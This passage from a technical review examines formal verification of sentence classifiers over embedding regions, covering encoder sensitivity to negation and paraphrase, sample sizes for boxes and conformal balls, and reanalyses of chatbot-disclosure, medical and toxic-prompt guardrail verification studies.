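"Am I speaking with a person?" and "Am I speaking with a chatbot?" ask opposite things, but both call for disclosure. "Aren't you a chatbot?" gets the same label despite its negation. Changing the drug name in a medical query changes the right answer, but the query is still medical. A region for either classifier can safely contain such variations.

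Most research on encoders measures changes of meaning rather than changes of label. Any sentence that needs a different label also means something different, so if every rewording is closer to the original than any sentence with a different meaning, it is also closer than any sentence with a different label. The reverse doesn't follow, so an encoder that places negations close to the original may still work for a topic classifier. It will cause problems for a sentiment classifier, because "profits rose" and "profits did not rise" need different labels.

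### How often short questions pass

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, measured the meaning version of this comparison for search queries. The method requires two finite lists of edits for each text $x$. One list, $G_{\text{inv}}$, holds edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms, a change from active to passive, or harmless typing differences. The other, $G_{\text{sig}}$, holds edits that change it, such as negations, different names or different quantities. The selective gap is

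$$\Delta^2(x)=\min_{x'\in G_{\text{sig}}(x)}\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert^2-\max_{x'\in G_{\text{inv}}(x)}\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert^2.$$

The squared distance from the original to the nearest listed change of meaning, minus the squared distance to the farthest listed rewording, is positive exactly when every listed rewording lies closer to the original than every listed change of meaning. Squaring the distances avoids square roots, so the proof assistant Lean can check the arithmetic with exact fractions.

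The first pilot used 209 questions of 10 to 20 tokens from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For each question, GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 versions with a different meaning, and three other language models checked them. Every pair of these three models agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.887.

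The gap was positive for 29.7% of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and for 19.6% with all-mpnet-base-v2, an open Sentence-BERT model. Koomullil had set targets of 80% and 60% in advance. The median gaps were −0.070 and −0.109, so for a typical question at least one sentence with a different meaning was closer than the farthest rewording.

Koomullil then repeated the comparison with one type of edit from each list at a time. These are some of the results for text-embedding-3-large:

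| Rewordings | Changes of meaning | Questions with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Case, spacing, punctuation | Different name | 96.7% |
| Synonyms | Different name | 91.3% |
| Case, spacing, punctuation | Negation | 86.5% |
| Free paraphrase | Different name | 84.7% |
| Synonyms | Negation | 83.6% |
| Reordering | Different attribute, such as a date | 45.5% |
| Free paraphrase | Different attribute, such as a date | 45.0% |

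Part of the improvement over 29.7% is automatic, because removing edits from a list cannot raise the maximum or lower the minimum. Each row therefore had to do at least as well as the full lists. The differences between rows are more informative, and they show that names are easy to tell apart while dates and numbers are hard. However, Koomullil chose this analysis after seeing the overall result.

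The full-list result is also sensitive to labelling errors, because a single wrong item among the 40 can reverse the sign. If 1% of the accepted edits were on the wrong list, about a third of the questions would have at least one misplaced edit. The judges' high agreement limits this problem but doesn't rule it out, since language models can make the same mistakes.

Koomullil works at a company, Ascendr, Inc., and proposes that language model providers include such certificates with their answers. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the poor result on short questions, because that result counts against the proposal.

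The certificate covers only the listed edits, so a positive gap over 25 rewordings does not guarantee that the gap stays positive when a 26th is added. Koomullil notes that lengthening the list of rewordings can only weaken the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the rewordings keep the meaning, which the proof assistant does not check.

### Encoders respond strongly to wording

Koomullil argues that the failures occur because a small edit that changes the meaning often alters one or two words, while a faithful paraphrase may replace most of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested this idea directly with 20 instructions and statements and nine encoder configurations. Each sentence had a reversal that kept most of its words and a faithful restatement that replaced nearly all of them. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the embedding farther than the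 reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

Frias also compared reversals with faithful versions that shared about the same proportion of words with the original. The reversal moved the embedding farther in 29 of 36 comparisons. So the embeddings reflect the change of meaning, but a large change of wording outweighs it. The test is small, and a single annotator labelled the sentences. Still, users choose their own words, so a region for unseen rewordings has to work even when the proportions of shared words differ.

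Examples from three other papers show how large these distances can be. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, started from the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) includes short phrases that an encoder matched wrongly, ranking a wrong match above the right one. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares versions of a 44-word sentence about research grants. The table converts each cosine to a distance between embeddings of length one.

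| Original | Rewording: cosine and distance | Different meaning: cosine and distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear headline | "study may boost fight against obesity": 0.88, 0.49 | Negated headline: 0.96, 0.28 | Cao, with the encoder bge-base |
| "effective student" | "high impact student": 0.689, 0.79 | "effective teacher": 0.892, 0.46 | *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* |
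| Funding "may be available" | "may very well be available": 0.96, 0.28 | Negated sentence: 0.98, 0.20 | *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, with the encoder SONAR |

These examples were picked to illustrate failures, so they can't show how common failures are. Cao's larger experiment, which gives a better idea, used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and a program negated the first sentence of each. Among the pairs rated most alike, the paraphrase was closer to the first sentence than the negation was in 77.25% of cases, averaged over the encoders. Among pairs rated roughly equivalent but with some important difference, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

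Cao's pass rate of 77% comes from comparing one paraphrase with one negation. Koomullil's 20–30% comes from comparing the farthest of 25 rewordings with the nearest of 15 changes of meaning, which is closer to what a region requires. The datasets and encoders also differ, so the number of edits may not explain the whole difference.

An encoder easily detects a change of names only if the edit brings in a new name. In *Do LLMs Understand Context?*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) took a sentence in which Renzo Furlan beats Thomas Johansson in a final and swapped the two players, which changes the winner but keeps the same words. The cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.94 for MiniLM and 0.99 for sentence-T5-base, both older encoders. Across a set of pairs chosen because they share most of their words, a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one only 64% of the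 time for MiniLM and 67% for sentence-T5-base, compared with 50% for guessing.

The distance to the classifier's boundary is what matters in the end, and ordinary paraphrases can cross that boundary. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase standard test sets for encoders. One of these, Banking77, tests whether a classifier can recognise what a bank customer wants, which is much like recognising the robot question. The five encoders lost between 4.7 and 6.3 percentage points of accuracy on it. A paraphrase that gets the wrong label lies outside every ball that a verifier could prove for the right label. Some of the loss may come from unfaithful paraphrases, since only language models checked the English ones, and they rated the similarity to the originals at between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5.

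### Long paragraphs

Koomullil's second pilot used 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens from the same dataset, with the same encoders and judges. The gap was positive for all 64 paragraphs with text-embedding-3-large and for 63 with all-mpnet-base-v2. With so few paragraphs, the true rates could be as low as 94% and 92%. The median gaps rose to 0.390 and 0.419. Free paraphrases against changed attributes, the hardest combination for short questions, passed every time with text-embedding-3-large.

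Rewordings of longer texts plausibly stay closer to the original. Frank and Afli found that paraphrasing hardly affected scores on a set of news articles averaging 461 words, while average scores fell on all eight sets of shorter texts. They suggest that each word has more influence on the embedding of a short text, so replacing a word moves the embedding farther.

But the same reasoning applies to changes of meaning, since one "not" among 110 words should move an embedding less than one among ten. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, tested this by inserting either a negation or a harmless article such as "the" into millions of sentences. They measured how far the two distributions of cosines overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). For the multilingual encoder LaBSE on English web text, the overlap was 0.36 for short sentences and 0.56 for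 sentences of all lengths, so greater length made negations harder to tell from harmless edits. The experiment does not measure how much length helps with rewordings, because adding an article changes a sentence much less than paraphrasing it does.

The size of Koomullil's gaps suggests another explanation. For a gap of 0.390, the nearest text with a different meaning must be at a squared distance of at least 0.390 from the original, so its cosine with the original is at most 0.805. In the 44-word sentence about grants, a negation left the cosine at 0.98. Changing one detail in a paragraph more than twice as long would rarely lower it to 0.8. GPT-5 probably rewrote much more of each paragraph than a single name or number. If so, the second pilot compares light edits with heavy ones and may provide little evidence about small changes in long texts.

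Results on other long texts are also a reason for caution. When Arumugam and colleagues altered names and relations in Wikipedia passages, MiniLM and sentence-T5-base ranked an equivalent pair above an altered one about 80% of the time. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) scored embedding models on whether they placed documents with typing noise closest to the original, followed by summaries and then by documents with shuffled words or sentences. On long documents, text-embedding-3-large scored only 0.243 out of 1. Shuffling is artificial, but the result shows that a long document can lose its meaning without its embedding moving far.

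Length also changes the scale of these distances. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and computed the average cosine between comments. With the encoder BGE, it rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150, so the typical distance between unrelated comments fell from about 1.05 to 0.88. A radius chosen on short texts would therefore be larger relative to the typical distance between long ones. With all-mpnet-base-v2 the cosine stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, so this effect cannot explain Koomullil's improvement with that encoder. Content also matters. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the crowding of long-text embeddings mainly to the number of distinct topics in each text.

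A positive gap did not keep Koomullil's search results stable either. Paraphrasing a long paragraph changed the ten documents retrieved in 63% of cases with text-embedding-3-large and 73% with all-mpnet-base-v2. The rewordings were closer to the original than the changes of meaning were ($d_{\text{reword}} < d_{\text{other}}$), but they still fell outside the radius within which the result stayed the same, because the retrieval scores of successive documents differed so little.

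For a classifier of chatbot questions, the short-question pilot is the better guide. "Are you a robot?" is shorter than any question in it.

### When a different sentence lies closer

In Cao's example, the negated headline is 0.28 from the original and the paraphrase is 0.49 away. Any ball around the original that reaches the paraphrase therefore contains the negation. If the negation needs a different label from the original, retraining could make that ball provable only by making the classifier mislabel the negation.

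A ball with a different centre may still work. In the numerical example, rewording D made every ball around $(1,1)$ fail. The original and all four rewordings lie within 0.71 of $(1.3,\,1.1)$, while the unwanted sentence is 1.03 away and the provable radius is 0.89. The rewording box also works. It runs from 0.8 to 1.8 in the first coordinate and from 0.6 to 1.6 in the second, so it excludes the unwanted sentence at $(0.4,\,1.6)$. The worst score in the box is 0.5.

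If a sentence that needs a different label lies in the convex hull of the rewordings, any ball, box or other convex region that contains all the rewordings also contains that sentence. The developer then has to use several smaller regions or change the embedding space.

Cao's remedy gives more weight to the dimensions in which negations differ most from paraphrases, without retraining the encoder. A ball in the reweighted space is an ellipsoid in the original one, so the remedy also changes the region's shape. Cao reports large improvements in recognising negation, but tasks that depend on negation need separate weights.

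Choosing a bigger or better encoder is less reliable. Frank and Afli tested three sizes of the Qwen3 encoder on similarity tasks, and paraphrasing reduced the smallest one's performance the least. Frias replaced the encoder in a deployed system for detecting changed instructions with the one that had done best in the matched comparison. The system kept a single cosine cutoff, which amounts to a ball of fixed radius. On new examples, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on changed and unchanged instructions) was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

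## How many example rewordings a region needs to hold unseen ones

A developer who draws a region around known rewordings hopes that new ones will also fall inside. If the new rewordings come from the same source as the known ones, probability theory gives the number of examples needed, which depends mostly on the region's shape. In 30 dimensions, a box may need about 570 examples to hold 90% of new rewordings, while a ball needs nine.

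### The tightest box around a set of examples

Start with a single coordinate. Suppose that $n$ rewordings come at random from some source, and that the box's limits in this coordinate are their smallest and largest values. One more rewording then arrives from the same source. Each of the $n+1$ values has the same chance of being the smallest, so the newcomer falls below the lower limit with probability $1/(n+1)$. It exceeds the upper limit with the same probability, and it lands between the limits with probability

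$$1-\frac{2}{n+1}=\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

This holds for any distribution of values, as long as ties are rare.

The new rewording is inside the box only if it lies between the limits in all $d$ coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{inside})=\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d.$$

The word-level boxes of Casadio and colleagues each enclose seven points in 30 dimensions. By the formula, a new rewording has a 75% chance of falling within a box's limits in any one coordinate, but only a 0.02% chance of doing so in all 30. Their later boxes enclose up to 17 points, so the chance for all 30 rises to at most 2.9%. A 50% chance takes 87 examples, and a 90% chance takes about 570.

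For 90% coverage, the formula gives roughly 19 examples per dimension. Without the compression from 384 dimensions to 30, each box would need about 7,300 examples. The convex hull of the same examples can't contain more new rewordings than the box and usually contains far fewer.

### Coordinates that depend on each other

Embedding coordinates are not independent. Principal component analysis removes the correlations between them, but a sentence unusual in one coordinate may still tend to be unusual in others. In the extreme case where all 30 coordinates rise and fall together, the box behaves as if it had one coordinate, and seven examples cover 75% of new rewordings.

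A simple argument gives a lower limit on coverage for every kind of dependence. Imagine the tightest box around all $n+1$ rewordings, including the new one. It has $2d$ faces, and one rewording holds each face in place, so at most $2d$ rewordings matter to the size of the box. The new rewording lies outside the box around the others only if it is one of these. Since it is no more likely than any other rewording to be among them,

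$$P(\text{outside})\le\frac{2d}{n+1}.$$

The table shows average coverage in 30 dimensions.

| Examples | Coordinates move together | Independent coordinates | Guaranteed for any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 75% | 0.02% | nothing |
| 17 | 88.9% | 2.9% | nothing |
| 100 | 98.0% | 54.9% | 40.6% |
| 570 | 99.6% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% |

With few examples, coverage depends almost entirely on how the coordinates are related, and the general bound gives no guarantee below 60 examples. The last two columns are nearly equal once there are several hundred examples, so a developer who doesn't know how the coordinates are related needs 599 examples for 90% coverage, only slightly more than if the coordinates were independent.

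More examples also widen the box. If the coordinates are normally distributed, a box around 570 examples is on average 2.3 times as wide in each direction as a box around seven. With a linear score, the margin must then be 2.3 times as large for the proof to succeed.

The chatbot boxes grew by a similar factor when Casadio and colleagues went from seven points to as many as 17. The average volume rose from $1.28\times10^{-30}$ to $1.83\times10^{-19}$, the figure in *NLP verification*, the journal version of their article. In 30 dimensions, that makes the sides about 2.4 times as long. If the coordinates were normally distributed, the extra points would lengthen the sides by a factor of only 1.3. Most of the remaining growth probably comes from Vicuna's rewordings, which the seven-point boxes did not include and which are farther from the original than a sentence with a dropped word is.

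### A guarantee for one particular box

These percentages are averages over all the sets of examples a developer could collect. A developer collects only one set, and the box built from it may cover less than the average. Being confident that a particular box reaches a given coverage therefore takes more examples than reaching it on average.

Let $\eta$ be the share of new rewordings that the developer is willing to miss, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of ending up with a worse box than that. Along each of the $2d$ sides, mark off the outermost strip that holds a share $\eta/2d$ of the source's rewordings. If at least one example lands in every strip, the box reaches into all of them, so it misses at most $\eta$ in total. All $n$ examples avoid a given strip with probability $(1-\eta/2d)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\eta/2d}$. The chance that some strip stays empty is therefore at most $2d\,e^{-n\eta/2d}$,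 and this is no more than $\delta$ when

$$n\ge\frac{2d}{\eta}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

For 30 dimensions, 10% missed and 95% confidence, this comes to about 4,250 examples.

That number is larger than necessary, because the argument requires an example in every strip. A sharper result from optimisation theory uses the fact that at most 60 examples determine the box. The chance that the box misses more than 10% of unseen rewordings is no greater than the chance of getting fewer than 60 heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. With about 730 examples, that chance is below 5%. By both results, the 7 or 17 points in the boxes of Casadio and colleagues are far too few for a general guarantee.

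### A ball sized by ranking distances

A 30-dimensional box needs so many examples because they have to fix 60 separate limits. A ball around the original sentence has only one limit, its radius. To set it, a developer collects $n$ rewordings, computes the distance of each from the original, and takes the $k$-th smallest distance as the radius. The distance of a new rewording is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so

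$$P(\text{inside})=\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

If the ball's radius is the 90th smallest of 99 rewordings' distances from its center, the ball covers a new rewording with 90% probability. This probability does not depend on the number of dimensions, so 99 rewordings give the same coverage in 4,096 dimensions as in 30. Nine rewordings are enough for 90% if the ball reaches the farthest of them.

Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies the same rank argument to a region in the internal space of a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. Distance in that space is the difference between two probability distributions. Ranking also keeps coverage close to the target. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives lower and upper limits on coverage, which are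 90% and 91% for a target of 90% with 99 examples.

The method works with any distance measure. If a developer ranks rewordings by their largest difference from the original in any single coordinate, the result is an ε-cube, a shape that every verifier accepts, with the same 90% coverage.

A ball that achieves high coverage from few examples can still be hard to prove, because it extends equally far in all directions, including ones in which rewordings hardly vary. How much this matters depends on the classifier. Suppose 30 independent coordinates have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, centred on the original sentence. The table shows how much a linear score can fall between the centre and the worst point of each region, in units of one weight times the standard deviation of one coordinate.

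| Region | New rewordings inside | Fall if all 30 weights are equal | Fall if only one weight is non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around 7 examples | 0.02% | 41 | 1.4 |
| Box around 570 examples | 90% | 92 | 3.1 |
| Cube sized by ranking | 90% | 88 | 2.9 |
| Ball sized by ranking | 90% | 35 | 6.3 |

When all the weights are equal, the ball needs a smaller margin than even the seven-point box, because it has no corners. If the classifier relies on a single coordinate, the order reverses and the ball becomes the hardest region to prove. Ranking with a cube needs fewer examples than the 570-example box but makes the proof only slightly easier.

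The 90% is again an average, taken over the random choice of both the calibration examples (those used to set the radius) and the new example, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) explains. With 99 distances, about 6% of developers would get a ball that covers less than 85%. Using the 95th distance as the radius instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage with more than 95% confidence.

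When a developer sets one radius for many sentences, its coverage is also an average across those sentences. Suppose the 99 distances come from 99 different questions, with one rewording each. The resulting radius covers 90% of rewordings across all such questions, but perhaps 99% for a question that people always phrase similarly and 50% for one that they phrase in many ways. Eleven rewordings of each of nine questions do not count as 99 separate examples here, because rewordings of the same question tend to have similar distances.

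A radius chosen by ranking may be larger than the provable radius. If so, the developer can count how many fresh rewordings fall within the provable radius instead. If 40 out of 100 do, verified coverage for that source is about 40%, plus or minus ten percentage points.

### Rewordings from a different source

Both the box formula and the ranking method assume that the examples and the new rewording are exchangeable, which *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines as having a joint probability distribution that stays the same under any reordering. If someone shuffled the 99 calibration rewordings together with the new one, nothing about them should help a reader guess which is new. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, which is weaker than independence.

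If one person wrote all the calibration rewordings, a second person with a different vocabulary may consistently write ones that lie farther from the original. The distance of a new rewording is then no longer equally likely to take each rank. Sampling the authors too, for example by asking 99 users for one rewording each, solves this problem.

A new language has the same effect, often more strongly. Suppose a ball covers 90% of English rewordings but only 30% of Spanish ones, and a fifth of users write in Spanish. Overall coverage is then $0.8\times90\%+0.2\times30\%=78\%$. Adding more English examples would not reveal the low Spanish coverage.

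An adversary breaks exchangeability by searching for a rewording outside the region. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes that the coverage guarantee then fails, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reports that worst-case changes push measured coverage far below the promised level. Both study how to restore the guarantee when the adversary can move an ordinary input by at most a known distance.

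If the adversary starts from an ordinary rewording and can shift its embedding by at most $r$, increasing the ball's radius by $r$ keeps the original coverage. But $r$ is hard to find, because nobody has a useful limit on how far a change of wording can move an embedding. The verifier would also have to verify the larger ball.

### Boxes around 9,900 toxic prompts

Kezins and colleagues built much larger boxes, which allow a rough check of the formula. They trained three guardrail classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the numbers that reach each classifier's last layer when it reads a prompt. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of implicit hate speech. They drew boxes around 9,900 harmful prompts and tested the boxes on 100 other harmful prompts and 100 benign ones.

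Before drawing a box, they rotated the coordinate axes to follow the main directions in which the examples vary, so that the box would fit more tightly. They found these directions with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method. They also applied the rotation to the classifier's weights, so its scores do not change.

They call the share of held-out harmful prompts inside the box its recall, and the share of benign prompts outside the box its precision. The second measure is usually called specificity. Precision normally means the share of prompts inside the box that are harmful, which can differ a good deal from specificity.

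| Classifier | Harmful prompts inside | Benign prompts outside | Precision in the usual sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, single box | 83% | 56% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single box | 23% | 89% | 68% |

Kezins and colleagues also split the harmful prompts into clusters using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without a preset number of groups, and drew a box around each cluster. For GPT-2, the share of benign prompts outside the boxes rose to about 65%, but the share of harmful prompts inside fell to about 61%. For Llama, at most 28% of the harmful prompts fell inside, and the share of benign prompts outside dropped to about 64%. For BERT, nearly all benign prompts fell outside, but clustering reduced the share of harmful prompts inside.

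The researchers attribute Llama's low recall mainly to the way the model spreads its representations of harmful text over a large, dispersed area. They also list high dimensionality among the limitations of boxes. The formula suggests that dimension explains much of the difference. The standard small GPT-2 passes 768 numbers to its last layer, and Llama-3.1-8B passes 4,096. With 9,900 examples and independent coordinates, the predicted recall is

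$$\left(\frac{9899}{9901}\right)^{768}\approx86\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(\frac{9899}{9901}\right)^{4096}\approx44\%.$$

GPT-2's 83% agrees with the prediction, given that the test used only 100 harmful prompts. Llama's 23% is too far below 44% for chance alone to explain, but the formula still accounts for a large drop.

Dispersion, in the sense of a large spread, cannot lower recall. If every embedding were ten times as far from the centre, the box around the examples would be ten times as wide and would contain exactly the same held-out prompts. An irregular distribution could lower recall, for instance if each prompt were extreme in a different coordinate. If the coordinates were independent, a 4,096-dimensional box would need about 78,000 examples to reach 90% recall.

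Fitting the axes to the examples may explain some of the remaining gap. The rank argument requires the new prompt and the examples to play the same role, but here only the examples determined the axes. Among thousands of possible directions, the method finds some along which these examples happen to lie close together, and new prompts need not be as close. If the true spread were the same in all directions, the spread of 9,900 examples along the narrowest fitted direction would be only about 36% of the true spread in 4,096 dimensions, and 72% in 768 dimensions. Neither the predictions above nor the bound of $2d/(n+1)$ strictly applies to a box with fitted axes. Fitting the axes on one half of the examples and the limits on the other half would restore the bound, though with half as many examples.

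Clustering makes this problem worse. A group of 350 prompts spans at most 350 directions, so in a 768-dimensional space a box with its own fitted axes has no width in the remaining 418. A new prompt will almost certainly fall outside it. In the final verification, the researchers allowed clusters as small as 350 prompts for GPT-2, 500 for BERT and 25 for Llama, all below the standard number of dimensions. If they rotated each cluster separately and kept all the axes, as their description implies, only clusters with more prompts than dimensions could have contained any held-out prompts.

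For the verification, the researchers rebuilt the boxes from all 10,000 harmful prompts. They found a counterexample in every configuration, with single and clustered boxes and with both thresholds they tried. The optimal threshold balances the two kinds of error. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful prompts in the evaluation set, so the classifier catches all 100.

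| Classifier | Optimal threshold | Harmful test prompts missed | Pessimistic threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 14% | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.003 |

The last column shows how low some of the prompts inside the boxes score. Kezins and colleagues attribute the counterexamples to these low scores. This is right for the single boxes, but it also means that the proofs were almost certain to fail. At the optimal threshold, BERT and GPT-2 miss about one harmful prompt in seven, so a box around all 10,000 should contain well over a thousand misclassified ones.

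The pessimistic threshold hardly helps. If the 100 evaluation prompts are a random sample of the 10,000, there is only a 1% chance that they include the lowest-scoring prompt. Otherwise, at least one prompt in the box scores below the threshold, which rules out a certificate.

The explanation is less complete for the clustered boxes. HDBSCAN leaves outliers unassigned, so the lowest-scoring prompts may lie outside all the clusters. The paper also reports one result per configuration, not the number of boxes that failed, so some boxes may be provable. Its mixture-model certificates, which give a probability, can still hold when a few prompts are misclassified.

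### Which rewordings counted as unseen

The formula predicts very low coverage for seven-point boxes, yet nearly half of the test rewordings of the chatbot questions fell inside the word-level boxes of Casadio and colleagues. This is partly because a rewording counts as covered if it falls in any of 3,400 boxes, many of which surround similar questions. Dependence between coordinates also raises coverage. In addition, the test rewordings closely resembled the ones used to build the boxes, since the researchers made both by applying the same kinds of edit to the same sentences.

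Some of the unseen rewordings were probably identical to the examples used to build the boxes. The rules for negation, verb tense, and singular and plural verbs appear to involve little randomness, so applying one of them to the same sentence again should usually give the same result. These are three of the eleven kinds of edit in the chatbot test set. If each kind supplied a similar number of rewordings, these three would make up about 27% of the set, and nearly all of their rewordings would be inside the boxes automatically. Random edits can also repeat. For example, a rule that deletes one inner letter has only about five possible results for "Are you a robot?".

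The final experiment seems to have tested the boxes on the same rewordings used to build them. The researchers generated up to 16 rewordings per sentence, five with character edits, six with word edits and five from Vicuna. They report how many of each kind they had before filtering by cosine similarity.

| Dataset | Character edits | Word edits | Vicuna | Sum | Test rewordings in the final results |
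|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 14,450 | 17,340 | 12,223 | 44,013 | 44,013 |
| Medical | 4,945 | 5,934 | 4,651 | 15,530 | 15,530 |

The totals match exactly in both datasets. For the medical queries, five Vicuna rewordings of each of the 989 sentences would have made 4,945, but the set is 294 short. The chatbot set is 2,227 short. A newly generated test set would be very unlikely to fall short by the same number.

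The results fit this reading. If each box contains its own rewordings, proving 70% of the boxes covers about 70% of the rewordings. On the medical data, Casadio and colleagues report that Marabou proved 70.61% of the unfiltered boxes and that the proved boxes held 70.05% of the test rewordings.

The filtered boxes need a correction, because the test set still includes the rewordings that the filter removed. The filter kept 96.2% of the medical rewordings, and Marabou proved 73.47% of the boxes. Multiplying the two gives 70.7%, close to the reported verified coverage of 70.6%. The same calculation comes within about three percentage points of every result in the final table. Rewordings that land in the box of a neighbouring sentence could explain most of the differences.

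The article does not state that the two sets are the same, so this is an inference from the numbers. If it is right, the 70.6% is mostly the verification rate in another form and is weak evidence about unseen rewordings. If we treat the boxes as 17 independent draws, those with certificates would contain about 2% of new rewordings from the same generators when the coordinates are independent, and at most 65% when they vary together. Rewordings that fall in neighbouring boxes would add to both figures.

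A cleaner test would use different sentences, generators and writers for the two sets. For example, researchers could build boxes from character and word edits and test them on Vicuna's rewordings, or ask people who had not seen any of the generated rewordings to rephrase the same queries. A hundred human rephrasings of randomly chosen queries would be enough to estimate verified coverage to within about ten percentage points.

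### What a region adds to plain testing

A developer who wants high accuracy on rewordings from a known source can simply test the system. If it mislabels at least 1% of the source's rewordings, the chance that it gets 299 random ones right is at most $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%. So 299 random tests without an error show with 95% confidence that the accuracy is above 99%.

Such a test covers the encoder as well as the classifier and has no embedding gap. People also check whether each label is correct, whereas a certificate shows only that the label stays the same. The table compares the number of random examples needed for 95% confidence in 30 dimensions.

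| Share of the source | Tests without an error | Ball reaching the farthest example | Box, simple formula | Box, sharper calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 29 | about 4,250 | about 730 |
| 99% | 299 | 299 | about 42,500 | about 7,300 |

Testing the classifier directly takes as many rewordings as sizing the ball, because the arithmetic is the same. A proved ball that reaches the farthest of 299 rewordings supports the claim that the classifier gives the chosen label to at least 99% of rewordings from the source. Running the classifier on those 299 rewordings would have supported the same claim without a proof. If Casadio and colleagues did reuse the rewordings in their final experiment, they could likewise have run the classifier on all 15,530 medical ones to learn how it labels them.

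The proof adds a guarantee about the worst case inside the region. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of rewordings. An attacker who tries 100 random ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one error, and a targeted search may be much quicker. If a region is proved and its label is right for every sentence in it, no search inside it can find an error. The guarantee also holds if the users change, as long as their sentences fall inside the region.

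The proof protects only against changes that keep the embedding inside the region, so an attacker can look for others that move it outside. If the permitted changes form a short list, such as every single-letter deletion, the developer can run the whole system on all of them and get an exact answer. This soon becomes impossible as the list grows, since a sentence of 20 words with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions. A proof over one box would cover all these versions if their embeddings fell inside it, but showing that they do would require limits on the encoder's output, which the proof doesn't provide because it starts after the encoder.

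## Checking which unwanted sentences fall inside

A region large enough to contain unseen paraphrases may also contain sentences that need a different label. If the verifier proves that the classifier gives the whole region the same label, the classifier will mislabel those sentences. The verifier works only with vectors, so someone has to look for such sentences separately.

### How unwanted sentences get in

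An unwanted sentence can fall inside a box for two reasons. The encoder may place "Are you a chump?" so close to "Are you a robot?" that a box built entirely from good rewordings contains both. Or the developer may include a bad rewording when building the box, such as Vicuna's "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", in which case the box contains that sentence wherever the encoder puts it.

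A better encoder may not help with bad rewordings. It would move "Are you a chump?" farther from the robot questions, perhaps out of the box. It would also move Vicuna's sentence farther away, but the box has to include that sentence, so the box would grow and might take in other sentences.

### Counting contaminated boxes

To measure contamination, Casadio and colleagues took sentences from the other class, reworded them with the same generators, and embedded the results. These embeddings form the set $U$. The embedding error is the share of boxes that contain at least one member of $U$. They also report the share of $U$ that falls in at least one box, which they call false positives.

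In the worst chatbot result, 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%) contained an unwanted sentence, and 101 of the 40,270 rewordings of other sentences (0.25%) fell inside a box. In the medical data, none of the 989 boxes contained any of the 12,709 unwanted rewordings. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but does not seem severe in practice.

The 0.09% figure understates how often a certificate covers an unwanted sentence. It appears to count only the contaminated boxes that the verifier proved, while dividing by all the boxes. That would explain why two classifiers tested on the same boxes and sentences had different numbers of false positives (27 and 72), since a classifier affects which boxes the verifier can prove but not where a sentence lands. The table divides by the approximate number of proved boxes instead. The Sentence-GPT encoders are larger models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion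 weights.

| Encoder and classifier, chatbot data | Proved boxes | Contaminated boxes | Share of proved boxes | Unwanted rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, ordinary training | 87 | 1 | 1.1% | 27 |
| Sentence-BERT, trained on the boxes | 541 | 1 | 0.18% | 72 |
| Sentence-BERT, trained on filtered boxes | 744 | 3 | 0.40% | 101 |
| Sentence-GPT 1.3B, trained on the boxes | 383 | 2 | 0.52% | 27 |
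| Sentence-GPT 2.7B, trained on the boxes | 395 | 1 | 0.25% | 18 |

Three of the 744 boxes are contaminated, so the best estimate of the contamination rate is 0.4%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1%. The number of contaminated boxes also doesn't show how many unwanted rewordings each one contains. In the second row, a single box holds 72, which must come from at least five different sentences because the researchers made at most 16 rewordings per sentence.

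Finding no contamination in $n$ independent cases still leaves a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on the contamination rate. For 989 medical boxes, the limit is 0.30%, or 0.41% if only the roughly 727 proved boxes count. For 12,709 rewordings it is 0.024%, but these are variants of only about 1,050 sentences, and variants of one sentence tend to land near each other. Treating each original sentence as one case raises the limit to about 0.28%.

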